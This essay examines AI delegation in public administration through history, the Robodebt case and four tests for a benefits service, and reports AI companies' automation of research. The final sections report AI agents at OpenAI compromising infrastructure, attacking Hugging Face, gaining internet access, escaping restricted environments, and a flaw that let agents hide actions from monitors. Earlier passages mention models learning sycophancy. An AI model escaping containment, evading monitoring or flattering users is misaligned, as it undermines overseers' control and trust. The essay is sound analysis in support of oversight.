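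*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of Chinese emperors to explain what AI may do to governments. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. A ruler who cannot check what reaches him keeps the right to decide but loses the capacity to govern. The first Ming emperor abolished the office of chancellor in 1380 so that he could rule directly. Over eight days in 1384, he received 1,660 documents raising 3,391 matters, or more than 400 matters a day. Later emperors had secretaries attach a draft reply to each document, and approving the draft was much easier than writing another.

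Under the earlier Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent military papers came to decide which ones the emperor saw first. Niu also retells how, in 207 BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Niu compares this to AI models that learn from human ratings, which can learn to agree with users who are wrong. None of these courtiers needed to take the throne to hold power, just as Cromer could run Egypt after 1882 without becoming khedive.

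*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that AI increasingly stands between people and their benefits, while the law on delegating decisions, giving reasons for them and reviewing them in court still assumes that human officials make them. A judge who asked Elena's official for her reasons would mostly get the AI's reasons.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries. Niu attributes this to such governments dealing with failures internally before the public hears of them. But the figures would look much the same if these governments made fewer mistakes, so the comparison is only weak evidence that failures stay hidden.

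### The case for delegation

AI systems that did what people asked could add more to positive sovereignty than foreign aid has. In the Congo, an AI that compared the payroll with school registers might find most of the teachers who don't exist within days. Anthropic has described a future in which AI keeps making work more efficient while humans still control the direction. In that future, The Decoder reports, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

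This would enlarge the capacity of whoever gave the orders. A president with 100 loyal officials and very capable AI might govern well, but he would need much less help from everybody else. Anthropic itself lists authoritarian surveillance among the risks of this future. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI followed its own instructions, just as drivers who each go where they choose can cause a traffic jam that none of them wanted.

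Defenders of delegation can reply that humans would still own the companies, elect the governments and write the regulations, and that shareholders can own an airline without knowing how to fly. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The company could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so a court could trace each action to the owners, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

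But those shareholders rely on auditors, journalists and rival managers who do understand airlines. Arbel and colleagues expect the goals of their companies to generally match those of the AIs in charge. An owner who could not follow the business might control little except how he used his dividends. Owners can also lose influence while keeping all their property, as English landowners did when industrialists overtook them. And a vote or a regulation is useful only if the state still carries it out. Even so, people hold these rights now and could use them to set terms while governments still need people.

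A ruler also doesn't have to understand every task she delegates. A health minister who cannot read an X-ray can still run a good health service. Similarly, Elena can judge her AI by a sample of its decisions. If her staff carefully recheck 400 randomly chosen decisions and find 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 3 and 7 per cent, even if the AI has made a million decisions.

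Experienced users of AI seem to supervise it a little like this. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, summarizes findings on users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. New users let it work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests they had learned when to step in and had not stopped paying attention.

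Sampling depends on checkers who can recognize a wrong decision, and even they will probably miss rare disasters. Suppose the AI wrongly cuts off one claimant in 10,000. Among a million claimants, 100 people lose their income, but a sample of 400 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them.

A second AI could check every case, and AI systems are getting better at such work. In one test, a system has to reproduce a published paper's results from its data and code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. But two AIs with similar training may make the same mistakes, and when they disagreed, an official would still have to decide which to believe.

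Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sensibly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They consider a loss of power permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. This makes the question practical enough to ask about a single public service.

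### Four tests for a public service

For any service that AI runs, people could ask:

- Can we set its aims?
- Can we judge its results?
- Can we replace the system?
- Could we manage if we lost it?

In Elena's country, parliament decides who should receive benefits and how much. If it raises the monthly payment for a disabled adult from 800 to 900 and the new amount arrives, people have set an aim. But some important aims are set in the details of how the system runs, such as whether to pay quickly and accept more false claims or check for longer and keep honest people waiting. If the AI's developer settled that balance years ago in another country, parliament controls less than it thinks. To control it, Elena would have to know that the choice existed, be able to change it, and see waiting times change as a result. Parliament would also need to be able to form its own view. Members who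 voted for 900 only because an AI recommended it, and who could not have argued for 850, would be setting the aim only in a weak sense.

Australia's government failed to properly judge the results of a much simpler system. From 2015 it used a scheme later known as Robodebt to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. A computer took each person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits while out of work for the other six, appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when she had truthfully reported no income. Through the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

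The mistake was easy to understand, and claimants and lawyers pointed it out early, but the government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019. Decisions made by an AI that weighed hundreds of facts about each person would be much harder to challenge. Elena would need some staff who could decide a claim from the original documents without the AI's summary, and claimants would need an appeal tribunal that could do the same.

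Her contract might let her dismiss the AI's supplier with six months' notice. She could test whether a rival could take over the records, rules and payments in that time by giving it a tenth of the claims for one month each year. These trials would cost money, but much less than discovering during a dispute that nobody else could run the system. She would also have to check that the rival was not using the same AI model under a different name.

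Now suppose that the AI stops working on the first of the month, and a million people expect money on the fifth. For a few weeks the agency could pay everyone what they received last month, which requires little more than a bank and an up-to-date list of recipients and amounts. Deciding new claims would be harder. If 60,000 arrive each month and an official can decide 15 a day over 20 working days, Elena needs 200 trained officials. With only 50, the backlog grows by 45,000 claims a month. But in an ordinary month the AI would do nearly all of the 200 officials' work, so a finance minister looking for savings would be tempted to cut their jobs.

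The officials would also need practice. *Working with AI* describes a law firm whose junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn once AI wrote the first drafts of some documents. HeadTopics reports that the firm then had junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together. Elena could have her staff decide some claims entirely by hand, which would be slower but teach them more.

The ability to manage without the system is probably the most expensive of these to keep, and losing it weakens the others. If the agency cannot pay people without its AI, Elena cannot safely threaten to dismiss the supplier, and ministers may avoid asking for changes that the supplier dislikes. Relying on the AI differs from relying on a power company because the AI decides who is too ill to work. Most cities could not manage for long without electricity, but nobody thinks that the power company governs them.

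### How far AI companies have delegated

AI companies have probably handed over more of their skilled work to AI than most organizations have. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it does everything without a human. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or higher, which includes work where AI does a large part under close human direction.

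The 26 per cent is a rough estimate that Anthropic drew from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that the size and wording of a staff survey made its results nearly useless for judging the overall risk.

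METR then studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain. Staff said they still mainly used AI to help with their work and did not hand whole projects over to it.

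Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. This may be a good reason, but the removal makes it hard for the public to judge the results of a technology that could affect everyone.

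OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that humans still choose the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its AI agents wrote. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. That figure covers about six months of work, as classified by an AI, and counts anything from a small correction to a rescue as an intervention. By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

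People already struggle to judge the results of AI work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a human. This may be the best use of scarce human attention, but it gives the monitors something like the power of the Tang eunuchs, because they determine what the people in charge see.

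OpenAI has also lost a little of its ability to manage without AI. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as more researchers turned to AI agents, and one team ended its sessions so it could spend the time on other improvements. The decision was reasonable, but researchers would have one fewer place to go for help if the agents were switched off.

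### Could the companies stop?

OpenAI did switch off some of its systems in 2026. In July it discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure during an incident in which they also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release, but other research continued.

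On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because early signs suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models. But OpenAI reports that it rose by 17.2 per cent for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. This is a good result if the aim was to keep one risky model in a secure place, but a poor one if the aim was to slow AI development, because most of the computers moved to other work.

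OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

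Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several other weaknesses earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

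In both cases people at OpenAI ordered a halt and the training stopped, so the company still controlled that decision. It was worse at judging what its systems were doing. It discovered both incidents only after the agents had got past its safeguards, and it needed other AI agents to find many of the remaining holes. Stopping was also easier than it would be for a public service. OpenAI's 11-day pause in training frontier models left nobody without food. If Elena switched off her benefits system for 11 days from the first of the month, a million people would miss their payment on the fifth, unless she had kept an up-to-date list and staff who knew how to use it.
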